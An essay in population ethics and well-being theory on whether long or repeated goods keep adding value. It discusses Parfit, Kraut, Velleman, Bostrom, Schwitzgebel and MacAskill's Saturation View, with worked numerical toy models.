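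An oyster may be the wrong sort of creature for the comparison. Kraut suggests that it might want to eat now but can't want to eat tomorrow, since it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. Perhaps its good moments never add up to more good over time. Jeff McMahan, reviewing Kraut's later book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly thinks an endless oyster life would be no different from an endless series of oysters that each live for a few hours or days.

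That may be right about oysters, but a person could face the same choice. Parfit (2004) imagines choosing between two futures for himself in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever, nothing bad happens to him, and the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each drab day is worth living, so their total value eventually exceeds the century's. Parfit would still choose the century, and he thinks no amount of drab life would be as good for him. The separate problems with infinite totals therefore make no difference here.

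### Accepting the sum

In *Theories of Well-being*, Crisp points out that if Jeremy Bentham's simple form of hedonism is right, there must be some length at which the oyster's life becomes preferable. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, but Crisp doesn't regard this as a conclusive objection, since others would choose the oyster's life if it were long enough.

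*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* defends switching with an argument adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer. With smaller numbers than the post uses, it runs like this:

1. Start with the splendid century, at 1,000 units a year. Raise every year to 1,001 and add a billion years at 0.0001 units each. Every original year is now better and all the new years are good, so the life as a whole is better.
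2. Compare this extended life with an oyster life of the same length at 0.01 units a year. The oyster has about fifty times the total and the average, spread perfectly evenly. So the oyster's life is better than the extended one.
3. If the oyster's life is better than the extended life, and the extended life is better than the century, then the oyster's life is better than the century.

The second step is the weakest. Someone who prefers the century thinks a hundred splendid years matter more than a larger total of faint pleasure. The extended life still has those hundred years, so they will prefer it to the oyster's life too. It is also unclear why well-being should be spread evenly within one life, since nobody is treated unfairly when one person has good years and then dull ones.

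The post also quotes Huemer's argument that people are bad at imagining large numbers. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. We can hardly tell a million years of mild pleasure from a billion, so we might not notice the point at which the oyster overtakes Haydn. This is a good reason to be less confident in our preference for Haydn, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken. Many people refuse the oyster because they think more of the same mild pleasure could never give them what Haydn had, not because they misjudge a total.

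### Higher and lower goods

John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, replied that any such difference must be one of quantity, so that a higher pleasure is just one with more value. Parfit sides with Mill. He accepts that each drab day has some value, but denies that this value is on the same scale as the century's.

Kraut thinks that a good belongs to a higher order if a sufficient amount of it is better than any amount of a lower good. A single moment of the higher good need not be better than a single moment of the lower one. McMahan observes that basking in the sun is sometimes preferable to listening to great music, even if no amount of basking could replace a decent supply of the best music. He also imagines a castaway who does little but enjoy lower goods such as sunbathing, swimming and eating coconuts. He thinks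 the man's well-being would be low, but that his life could still be worth living.

Kraut compares the oyster to a student who writes only C papers and, however many they write, is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. But how good a student is depends on the standard of their work, which nobody expects to rise just because they write more. Whether well-being accumulates is the point in dispute, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Kraut. He admits that he can't explain why higher goods outrank lower ones, and doesn't think he needs to. He thinks that knowing what a mildly pleasant taste and the great human goods are like is enough to justify ranking the great goods higher.

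McTaggart held that a certain amount of love is better than any amount of any other good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*. The value of other goods approaches a limit as their quantity grows, but the value of love has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with what he says about the oyster, since the value of its pleasures should also have a limit. The two claims are consistent if no finite human life could contain enough love to reach that limit.

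### A chain of small trades

Higher and lower goods are hardest to separate into categories when many other goods fall between them. Parfit notes that Mozart and muzak may seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is only slightly below Mozart, other composers are only slightly below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Friendships and other experiences vary in quality just as gradually.

We can use this to build a chain of lives. Someone living the splendid century could trade it for twice as many years at 10% lower quality. Surely she should accept, since 200 years at 900 units look better than 100 years at 1,000. She then gets the same offer again and again. After 110 such trades, her life has less than 0.01 units a year, no better than the oyster's, but lasts about 10³⁵ years. If every trade is an improvement, and improvements add up, the last life is better than the first.

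Anyone who prefers the century has to say where this argument goes wrong. They could reject one particular trade by claiming that no amount of extra time can make up for that small loss of quality. But it is hard to choose a plausible trade to reject, because there is no obvious reason why losing 10% of quality should matter so much more at the fortieth trade than at the thirty-ninth.

Kraut mentions a possibility that would avoid such a sudden break, though he doesn't adopt it. Each further year of a good might add less than the last, so that its total value approaches a limit. Suppose that a life of T years at a quality of q units a year is worth

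V = 200q × (1 − 2^(−T/100))

A life of a given quality then gets half of its possible value in the first century, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. The formula is invented to illustrate what happens to the chain.

| Trades made | Years | Units per year | Simple sum | Value with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 900 | 180,000 | 135,000 |
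| 2 | 400 | 810 | 324,000 | 151,900 |
| 3 | 800 | 729 | 583,200 | 145,200 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 478 | 6.1 million | 95,700 |
| 110 | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 0.009 | 1.2 × 10³³ | 1.9 |

The first two trades improve her life, the third leaves her slightly worse off, and after the seventh she is worse off than if she had kept her original century. No trade crosses a line between higher and lower goods. She should refuse the third because a life at 729 units can never be worth more than 145,800, and she already has more than that.

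A drawback of this view is that later years count for less even if she enjoys them just as much. In the 800-year life, the second 400 years add only about 6% as much value as the first 400. A classical utilitarian will ask why equally enjoyable years should add less. One answer is that they repeat what she has already had, but that makes variety good in itself. If she always found something new to do, a ceiling on the value of her life would need a separate defence.

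Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, gives a different reply in his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*. The argument depends on "better than" being transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Temkin denies that this always holds. Every trade in the chain could be an improvement while the last life is still worse than the first, because different considerations can matter in different comparisons. The longer life is better when two lives are almost equal in quality, but a splendid life is better than a barely conscious one even if it is shorter.

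This has the advantage of fitting what many people believe about each pair of lives, but it is hard to accept that "better than" could work this way. Parfit, discussing a similar puzzle about populations, compares "worse than" to height. If Ann is no taller than Bob, and Carl is shorter than Ann, then Carl can't be taller than Bob. There is also a practical problem, because if each new life is better than the last, the woman should be willing to pay a little for every trade. If the century is better than the life she ends up with, she should then pay to go back to where she began. She could look ahead and refuse the first trade, but she would be turning down something she regards as an improvement.

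A ceiling seems easier to accept than giving up transitivity, at least within one life. It also assumes less than Parfit's view that the century and the eternity lie on different scales. But none of the replies is easy to accept, and Parfit says his own view about the best things in life sometimes seems crazy to him.

### The order of events

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that a life's value is not the sum of the value of its moments, because it depends partly on how the life's events relate to one another. His argument does not rely on a distinction between higher and lower goods.

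If we score two lives decade by decade, one might climb from 1 to 8, from a deprived childhood to a happy retirement, while the other falls from 8 to 1. Both lives add up to 36, but Velleman thinks most people would judge the first to be better. A sceptic could suspect them of tacitly assuming that misery is worse in old age than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people asked to explain their preference would probably just say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse.

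He doesn't think later goods count for more just for being later. A politician who knew nothing else about his life might well not care whether his ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care if he learned that the later success would complete a long climb and the earlier one would come before a collapse. He might also prefer winning an election after years of work to winning the lottery and retiring, even if both made him equally well off from then on, because the election would make his earlier efforts worthwhile and the lottery would make them unnecessary.

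Velleman makes a similar point about marriage. Two people each have ten unhappy years with a spouse. One works through the problems with their spouse and becomes happy. The other divorces, remarries, and is just as happy from day to day. The first ten years were equally bad for both, but Velleman thinks they were redeemed for the person who stayed married and wasted for the one who divorced.

These examples make it plausible that people care about more than the sum, but what they care about may not always be well-being. Someone might want a life with a good story, just as they might want to be remembered, without being better off for having one. According to McMahan's review, Kraut rejects the idea that an upward or downward slope by itself changes someone's lifetime well-being.

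Velleman's view also doesn't guarantee that the splendid century is better than a long enough oyster life. If a good story added to the sum and doubled the century's value, the oyster would need twenty million years to match it instead of ten million. For the century to stay better however long the oyster lives, the story would have to limit how much further moments can add. Perhaps it does, since another million years in a warm bath add nothing new to the oyster's story. But Velleman's examples compare lives with equal sums of well-being, so they don't show whether a better story can outweigh a sum that grows without limit.

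### From one life to a whole population

The same puzzle arises when we add up value across people instead of years. Suppose ten billion people each have a life worth 100,000 units, the same total as the splendid century. If we simply add up these values, a population of more than 10¹⁵ people whose lives are worth 1 unit each would be better. Parfit gives the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, for any population of, say, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, the existence of some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

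Parfit finds this very hard to believe. Huemer, in *In Defense of Repugnance*, accepts it and holds that a big enough increase in the number of worthwhile lives can make up for any loss of quality. McTaggart accepted it too. He expected some moralists to find it repugnant but saw no reason to think they would be right.

A person can be led to the Repugnant Conclusion without believing in simple addition. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox starts with a population A of, say, ten billion people at a level of 100. Population A+ adds ten billion more at 50, who live across an ocean, unknown to the first group. Their lives are well worth living and they harm nobody, so A+ doesn't seem worse than A. In population B, the same number of people as in A+ are all at 80. The worse-off group has gained 30 each, the better-off group has lost only 20 each, and everyone is now equal. So B seems better than A+,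 and if A+ is not worse than A, then B can't be worse than A either. Yet most people think it is worse to have twice as many people who are all less well off. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends repeating moves like these until the lives are barely worth living.

Parfit tries to resist the conclusion by appealing to the best things in life. In his version of the chain, Mozart's music disappears at one step, Haydn's at the next, and Venice and Verona later. He suggests that a change can be for the worse if one of the best things disappears, even when the people affected gain overall. He thinks we would have to object at the start, when we lose Mozart's music. By the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, which is hardly worth defending at the expense of people who are badly off. He finds the conclusion less repugnant if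 everyone in the huge population could have one of the best experiences once in their lives. He also insists that preventing great suffering can't rank wholly below preserving great art.

But an answer to the puzzle about one life doesn't commit anyone to the same answer about populations. In *Value Holism*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2011) defends two claims that he treats as distinct. The first is that the value of a moment in someone's life depends on what happens at other moments. The second is that the value of adding a life to the world depends on which lives already exist. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. For example, a longtermist could judge each whole life as Velleman does and then add up the results.

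That combination is easy to defend. The moments of one life belong to a single person, who can look back on her early struggles and see that they led somewhere. No one lives through the lives of ten billion people, so their lives don't need to form a good story together. Parfit (2016) calls the view that anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living the Simple View. It is compatible with different accounts of how the moments within a life combine.

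A ceiling on the value of each life would also leave the total across people uncapped, because each new person starts from zero. The Repugnant Conclusion would still follow, since enough lives worth 1 unit each would outweigh any fixed number of excellent ones. A theory has to change how the values of lives combine to block it, as the Saturation View does by having near-copies add less and less value.

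The idea of higher goods would make a bigger difference if it were applied to populations. Then a future full of muzak and potatoes, however many people it contained, might never be as good as a much shorter one with enough great art, love and understanding. But a long future could contain those goods too, and nothing in Parfit's argument implies that further generations who enjoy them would add less and less value. Accepting his argument would therefore be a good reason to care more about whether the best things survive, but not to care less about whether humankind does.

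## Whether repeated goods keep their value

A person can get tired of Mozart even though his music is as good as it ever was. Conversely, a good might add less value to the world the more often it occurs, even if everyone who has it enjoys it fully. For example, if a billion people each heard the same symphony once, at separate performances, and loved it, the billionth performance might still add less value than the first.

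Boredom doesn't reduce the longtermist sum, because each generation consists of new people. But if goods lose value when they are repeated, later generations could be just as happy as earlier ones and still add less value.

### Whether interesting things run out

In 1997, members of the Transhuman Mailing List discussed whether an immortal would run out of interesting things to learn. In a message quoted in Bostrom's *Infinite boredom?* (1997), Mitchell Porter observed that there are infinitely many facts about numbers, but not necessarily infinitely many interesting ones. Real novelty might run out, leaving only "qualitative eternal recurrence". Or interesting facts might never run out but become harder to find, until the rare surprises no longer make up for the aeons of dull work between them. Another member, John Clarke, expected boredom to become less of a problem as intelligence increased.

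Bostrom replied that facts are interesting only to somebody, not in themselves. He guessed that a fairly small part of the brain produces the feeling of interest, and that evolution connected this feeling to certain things because that helped our ancestors survive on the savanna. People could in principle change the connection, even to the point of finding every idea fascinating. He expected future beings to set their curiosity at whatever level best served their other goals.

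That would cure boredom, but it doesn't answer Porter. Someone thrilled by her billionth dull fact about numbers has still only learned another dull fact. Williams would say she has stopped noticing how little is left for her. Bostrom could answer that she has missed nothing, because on his view being interesting is just a relation between a fact and a mind.

He takes the other possibility more seriously in a later book. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which nobody needs to work and people can redesign their own minds. They need never feel bored, so what remains is whether their lives would be boring objectively. The answer may differ from one good to another. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, Bostrom allows that a few decades of study might permanently use up the interest that one person can get from Shakespeare. But a cup of tea is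 "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. (Tea is an example of what Fischer calls a repeatable pleasure.)

Machines could produce new art faster than anyone could get through it, but Astral Codex Ten reports that Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If she did, she could adjust her standards slightly to care about finer differences. He also doubts that a life with no room for further growth would be monotonous. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules.

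In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might ration their mysteries, like someone saving the last bottles of a good champagne. This would help with boredom, but it wouldn't increase the number of mysteries. A woman with a thousand mysteries can solve them all in a year or one every decade for ten thousand years, and either way she gets a thousand discoveries. If the discoveries are worth 1,000 units in total and each year of drinking tea is worth 1, then after a thousand years the tea will have contributed as much as the discoveries, and it will go on contributing after that.

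Tea therefore seems to keep adding value to a long life, but the value that renews is its value to the person drinking it. Bayesian Investor's book review *Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that Bostrom also asks whether astronomical numbers of people would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. A population that large might drink 10³⁰ nearly identical cups of tea, and it is less obvious that the last cup adds as much value to the world as the first.

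### A universe that happens twice

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks what repetition is worth when nobody can notice it. Suppose the universe begins with a Big Bang and later collapses, and then exactly the same history happens again. A duplicate of you lives the same life, with no memory of the first time. If one run of history has a positive value of x, there are four simple views about how repetition affects that value.

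| View | Value of two runs | Value of endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | x | x |
| Linear value | 2x | Infinite |
| Diminishing returns | More than x, less than 2x | Finite or infinite |
| Loss of value | Less than x | Lower still, perhaps infinitely bad |

The longtermist sum assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of goods. One might object that the *Mona Lisa* is precious partly because there is only one, and that if there were a billion, none would be worth much. Schwitzgebel wonders whether valuing scarcity this way is only a habit picked up from markets, where people pay more for scarce things.

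Schwitzgebel's own argument concerns a goldfish with a thirty-second memory, which takes two minutes to swim round a ring-shaped pool. On every lap it sees the same reeds and meets the same fish, and they delight it as if they were new. If we paused it and explained the situation, it would still want to carry on, and preventing it from doing so would harm it, however many laps it had already done. Schwitzgebel concludes that repeating a good still adds value, which rules out the views that repetition leaves the total value unchanged or reduces it.

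He allows that the first run may be special. An earlier blog post, *Duplicating the Universe* (2015), gives the example of the first person on the moon, since nobody in the second run can be the first ever to walk there. Each further run may therefore add less value. But if the added value does not shrink towards zero, endless runs will still have infinite value.

The goldfish example shows that repetition can be good for whoever experiences it, but not how much value each repetition adds to the world. The goldfish would be equally keen to continue whether the value added by each lap shrank towards zero or levelled off above it, so we can't infer from its keenness which is right.

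The philosopher Ben Bramble takes a more extreme view about single lives, holding that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's well-being. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for him. If repeated pains still make a life worse, he has to explain why pleasures are different. If they don't, an eternity of pleasure can be no better for someone than an eternity of suffering. In that case, a woman who had already felt a certain pleasure and a certain pain would have no reason to prefer endless repetitions of the pleasure to endless repetitions of the pain.

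That is very hard to believe. A milder view, on which repetitions count for less but always count for something, avoids this result, because each further pleasure still makes her life a little better and each further pain a little worse.

### Variety and Homogeneity

The philosopher William MacAskill considers repetition across people in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which presents ideas he developed with Christian Tarsney. He describes two worlds with the same vast number of inhabitants. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, the best lives are only slightly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are alike in their bodies, personalities, talents or achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives an identical life.

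Many people think that Variety is better. But Homogeneity has more total well-being, higher average well-being and less inequality, so most theories of population ethics favour it. MacAskill proves that any theory must do so if it accepts two principles:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, then that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of well-being, then they are equally good.

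To illustrate the proof with three people, suppose Variety consists of Ann, a marine biologist with a well-being of 100; Ben, a composer with 98; and Cara, a mountain guide with 96.

1. Raise Ben and Cara to 100 while they remain a composer and a mountain guide. By Pareto, this improved world is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity contains three copies of Ann, all at 100. The improved world also has three people at 100, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good.
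3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

Someone who values variety can accept the first step, because it leaves the three lives as different as they were. The second step removes the variety, and the natural response is to reject Anonymity. But rejecting Anonymity isn't enough to defend variety if Ben and Cara could themselves have lived Ann's life. Homogeneity would then be better for both of them and worse for nobody, so Pareto alone would favour it.

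The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects on these grounds that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies in his follow-up to the essay, also called *The Saturation View*, that variety is a feature of the world as a whole, not a benefit to anyone in it. He would keep both principles only for comparisons in which variety stays the same. He points out that anyone who thinks art, knowledge or nature has value apart from its benefits to people must limit Pareto too. But a classical utilitarian doesn't think they have such value, and can accept that Homogeneity is better.

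### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill gives four arguments for variety. In one, he asks us to imagine a wonderful moment of falling in love or creative insight, better than anything people have felt so far. Another moment would be slightly better and take the same resources to produce, so the world repeats that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. This feels to him like a tremendous loss. He connects it with the principle of plenitude, a tradition going back to Plato which holds that a perfect God would create many kinds of worthwhile life rather than only the best kind.

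In another argument, MacAskill imagines that you could live for an extraordinarily long time and had to choose whether to relive your best possible experience over and over or have a wide range of wonderful ones. He thinks most of us would choose the range, even if we knew that repetition would never bore us. He then applies an old utilitarian idea, that we should judge an outcome by imagining that we had to live through every life in it. If we would want variety in that combined life, we should also want the lives in an outcome to differ from one another.

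The preference for variety is plausible within one life but harder to extend to a population. A woman who chooses the varied life has all of its experiences, whereas nobody has all the experiences in Variety. MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, so that "we are all living one life". But if those boundaries don't matter, the boundaries between moments in one life might not matter either. Every moment of experience would then count separately, wherever it occurred, and total value would again be a simple sum. MacAskill recognises both options, so the argument depends on choosing to treat humankind as one long life rather than as a collection of moments.

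The third argument is that many goods seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. But these examples concern works and achievements. The thousandth traveller had better maps and knew that the journey was possible, so she achieved less, but she may have felt as much awe when she arrived. A further argument would have to show that her awe was worth less because others had felt it before.

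Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps solve several other problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion. The essay *God Mode Is Boring* similarly claims that Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes repels us mainly because it is monotonous. If all its inhabitants had different but faint pleasures, that world would be less dreary, but it would still seem much worse than one with ten billion excellent lives. Monotony is therefore probably only part of what puts people off.

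### Explaining the preference away

MacAskill considers two ways to explain why people prefer Variety without supposing that variety is valuable in itself. The first is that variety helps people explore and learn, and they may keep preferring it even in an imaginary case where it has no further use. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* similarly argues that variety is valuable because it helps people discover, in their own lives, what is worth caring about. The second is that people are hedging, since we don't know for certain what is valuable and a mixed future is more likely to contain at least some of it.

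MacAskill accepts that variety is useful and that hedging is often sensible, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he has allowed for both. This is a weak reply, because a preference for variety could persist anyway, just as someone behind thick glass at the top of a tower may still feel afraid although she knows she can't fall. Still, neither explanation shows that the preference is mistaken, only that it is weaker evidence that Homogeneity is worse.

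*The Reified Referent*, a response to MacAskill, offers a third explanation. Repetition bores us in our own lives, so when we picture Homogeneity from outside, we feel a boredom that nobody inside it feels. In the paper's example, two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The experiences are all equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. If the varied world is better, it isn't better for either of them.

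A defender of variety can reply that nobody feels the total well-being of the world either. *The Reified Referent* answers that adding counts only what individuals feel, while a discount for similarity brings in a relation between them that nobody feels. But adding is also a choice about how to combine people's experiences, as one commenter points out, and it needs a defence too.

The sealed rooms illustrate a drawback of valuing variety well, but they would settle the matter only if no outcome could be better without being better for somebody. Longtermists can't easily rely on that principle, because a large part of their sum comes from people who will never exist if humankind dies out soon. On a common view, never existing is not worse for anyone. Someone who holds that view but thinks those people's absence would make the world worse already accepts that a world can be worse without being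 worse for anybody.

### Whether a long future must repeat itself

If repeated goods do add less value, this lowers the longtermist sum only if the future contains a lot of repetition. In *The Horizon of Everything Human*, written around 1700, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argues that if humanity stayed as it is for long enough, most of what people said would repeat what others had already said. New people would even live lives that seemed, to the senses, just like earlier ones. *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence* (2018) quotes Leibniz's conclusion that he would one day be living in Hannover again, working on the history of Brunswick and writing to the same friends.

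In *Apokatastasis panton* (1715), Leibniz imagines a book of 10,000 pages, with 100 lines on each page and 100 letters in each line. That makes 100 million letters, which can be arranged in only finitely many ways. If a finite number of books could describe everything that people might do, people with endless time would have to repeat themselves.

Endless time alone does not guarantee that people like us will recur. If the world can be in only finitely many states, at least one state must recur, but it need not be one with Leibniz in it. The universe could settle into a single dead state and stay there. To get endless near-copies of us, Schwitzgebel needs further assumptions, such as that particles keep moving at random forever after the stars have died, so that any arrangement with some chance of occurring will occur again and again.

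Even a very large finite future need not bring the repetition Leibniz described. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1,000, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, possible pages of 1,000 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ made sense, that would still leave 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest longtermist scenario contains 10⁴⁵ lives. If everyone in it wrote a page every second for a century, they would produce about 3 × 10⁵⁴ pages without having to repeat one, and human lives can vary in far more ways than pages can.

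Humankind will therefore not run out of different lives on any of the longtermist forecasts, but people might still choose repetition. MacAskill worries that if digital minds are possible, a future civilisation could look for the mind that produces the most well-being from a given amount of resources and copy it as often as it can. That would be a choice, and a civilisation that lasted a billion years would be no more bound to make it than one that lasted a century.

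### How different is different enough

Most of those 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pages differ only trivially. Replacing "handsome" with "pretty" on a page of *Emma* makes a different page but adds little to literature. Lives can also differ in ways that don't seem to matter. So if further lives become less valuable over time, it must be because they are the same in kind as earlier ones, not because they are exact copies.

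How soon that happens depends on how finely we divide lives into kinds. Suppose we sort them by ten features, such as how much love, discovery and physical adventure they contain, and grade each feature from one to ten. There are then 10¹⁰ kinds of life, and even the most cautious longtermist scenario, with 10¹⁴ lives, would average 10,000 lives of each kind. But with a hundred features there are 10¹⁰⁰ kinds, and even 10⁴⁵ lives would leave almost all of them empty, so the same future can look hardly repetitive at all.

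One way to avoid choosing is to count only exact copies as repetitions. MacAskill discusses a view of this sort, which Bostrom examined and argued against in 2006. On this view, two identical minds having the same experience amount to one experience, so the second adds nothing. But if an object in the background of the second experience were a slightly different colour, that experience would count in full. The best future could then consist of a huge number of almost identical lives, which is hardly the variety people want. In the comments on *Duplicating the Universe*, Schwitzgebel also doubts that one minor difference could matter so much.

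MacAskill instead treats exact copies and near-copies alike. On his view, a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and so does a life that differs from it only in the colour of something in the background. The value of further lives falls gradually as similar ones accumulate. This seems more sensible, but it requires a way to judge how similar two lives or experiences are.

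MacAskill suggests comparing experiences by features such as the type of pleasure, the senses involved, complexity and subject matter. He treats the choice of features as partly a moral judgement, because only some differences make for "variety worth having". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The Saturation View* objects that if minds are computations, there may be no limit to how complex they can be, and so no limit to how many distinct experiences they could have. MacAskill could answer that many of those differences are not worth having, but then we can't discover the number of kinds by studying minds. Someone who says humankind will run out of new kinds of good life is relying on a judgement that the remaining differences don't matter.

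People could also keep finding new kinds of valuable life by changing themselves. *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) suggests that an immortal person who did this might become too strange for her present self to care about. But that strangeness would not make our distant descendants' lives any less good for them. MacAskill thinks that a future containing only human-like lives, however diverse, might miss most of the valuable kinds. If he is right, many kinds remain to be found, and someone who values variety this much would expect new lives to keep adding value for a very long time, as long as they weren't just copies of earlier ones.

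## A formula in which near-copies add less

Someone who values variety still has to decide how much a near-copy adds. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines computers that can run conscious human lives. We could run one woman's life, Alice's, N times, or run the lives of N different people once each. Nobody outside observes the computers, so our only reason to run a life is that it is good in itself. Copying Alice would probably be cheaper, because it takes one brain scan instead of N. We should therefore copy Alice if every copy counts in full, but if only the first run counts, the other copies add no value.

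The Saturation View, which MacAskill set out in Forethought's April 2026 draft, is a compromise between these answers. In Forethought's follow-up, he said he and Tarsney were working on a more polished paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### From experiences to value

MacAskill's calculation has four steps:

1. Arrange all possible kinds of experience in a space, with similar kinds close together.
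2. For each good experience that somebody has, add intensity to its own kind and to nearby kinds. Better experiences add more. Keep a separate count for bad experiences.
3. Turn the intensity at each point into value, using a function that rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling.
4. Add up the value across the whole space, and subtract the matching total for bad experiences.

In symbols:

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

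Here s is a kind of experience, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience of that kind. The function φ turns intensity into a number between 0 and 1, and C(s) is the most that kind can contribute. The integral adds up the results over the space, and μ measures the size of each region.

MacAskill illustrates this with a toy model of nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. The centre cell holds only experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the eight outer cells hold all the others. An outer experience divides its well-being equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner experience is split among four cells and an edge experience among six. An experience in the centre affects only the centre. A cell with intensity x is worth x/(x + 1), which is always less than 1, so the whole grid is worth less than 9.

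Suppose people have 60 units of well-being, all of one edge kind. Six cells get 10 units each, and each cell is worth 10/11, for a total of about 5.45. Another 60 units of the same kind raise the value of each cell to 20/21 and the total to 5.71, so they add only 0.26.

If people instead have the original 60 units spread evenly over the four corner kinds, each corner cell has an intensity of 3.75. Each edge cell touches two corners and gets 7.5, and the centre touches all four and gets 15. The corner cells are then worth 0.79 each, the edge cells 0.88 each and the centre 0.94, for a total of about 7.62. Even 21 units spread this way are worth slightly more than any amount of well-being of a single edge kind.

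Limiting the value each kind can contribute is not enough to limit the value of the whole world. If there were infinitely many kinds and each could contribute as much as the last, total value would have no limit, even though near-copies would add less and less. MacAskill rules this out by assuming that the maximum contributions of all the kinds add up to a finite number. Someone could value variety as much as he does and reject that assumption.

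### Faint pleasures and long shots

In the toy model, a world of only faint pleasures is worth less than 1, however many people enjoy them. A single edge experience with a well-being of 1.2 is worth 1. MacAskill can therefore deny the Repugnant Conclusion, the view that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones.

MacAskill also answers Parfit's argument for it, in which worse-off people are added to an excellent world and well-being is then evened out at a higher average. He accepts these moves only when the kinds of experience stay the same. A world with only faint pleasures would have lost some kinds altogether, because he thinks a flash of creative insight can't be barely enjoyable in the way a bike ride can.

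His answer works less well for what Parfit calls rollercoaster lives, in which great joys only just outweigh great pains. These lives are barely worth living overall, yet they can contain every kind of joy. MacAskill prefers to apply the formula to experiences rather than whole lives. He accepts that a large enough population of rollercoaster lives could then be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, and this doesn't seem repugnant to him.

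This looks worse in the toy model, where joys of all eight outer kinds can bring the good side close to 9, but pains of a single corner kind never subtract more than 4. An enormous population whose agony almost equals its joy could therefore be worth nearly 5, which is more than any number of purely blissful lives of one corner kind, since those would be worth less than 4.

The ceiling also limits fanaticism, the implication that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats a certain, very great good. If the best possible world is worth V_max, a certain outcome worth V(B) beats any gamble that succeeds with a probability below V(B)/V_max and otherwise yields nothing. In the toy model, the world worth 7.62 beats every gamble whose chance of success is below about 85%, whatever the prize. The limit is weak for outcomes far below the ceiling. A gamble could beat a certain outcome worth only 0.009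 with a chance of success just above one in a thousand.

MacAskill considers someone who keeps trading a good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much well-being. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about one in 5 × 10²¹. On the Saturation View, she has a reason to stop earlier. If she starts with 60 units of one edge kind and every trade offers more of the same, the first two trades are worth making but the third isn't. Even if it succeeded, the third would raise the value by only 0.09%, which doesn't make up for the 0.1% risk of losing everything.

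### What other people's lives have to do with it

Suppose we can add either 12 units of top-edge well-being or 6 units of bottom-edge well-being. In an empty world, the 12 units are worth 4 and the 6 are worth 3, so we should choose the top edge. But if people in a distant galaxy already have 60 units of top-edge well-being, our 12 units add only 0.08 in value, while the 6 bottom-edge units add 1.52. We should then choose the bottom edge, even though our choice doesn't affect the people in that galaxy.

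MacAskill therefore has to give up separability, as does anyone who values variety for its own sake, because how much variety a life adds depends on which other lives exist.

He argues that the damage is limited. If two populations' experiences reach no part of the space in common, their values add up, and he assumes that any one experience reaches only a tiny part. The ancient Egyptians would matter to our choice only if the people we might create would be very like them. If trillions of exact copies of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks preferring to create something new would be natural.

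Tarsney and colleagues had earlier argued that another theory, which sums averages, avoids only a narrow version of the Egyptian objection and is still vulnerable to slightly modified ones. This formula seems to have a similar problem. A commenter on Forethought's Effective Altruism Forum post points out that the value of what we do could depend on whether aliens too far away for us to detect have experiences like ours.

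MacAskill offers a more speculative defence, based on the idea that separability is easier to give up within one life. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, and MacAskill suggests that these relations might not require any causal link. If a broken teletransporter produced a perfect psychological copy of you by luck, he thinks the copy would still be you. If so, these relations already hold between you and any near-copies of you elsewhere in the universe. Lives that make one another less valuable would then be, to some degree, parts of one life, and our preference for variety within a life would apply to them.

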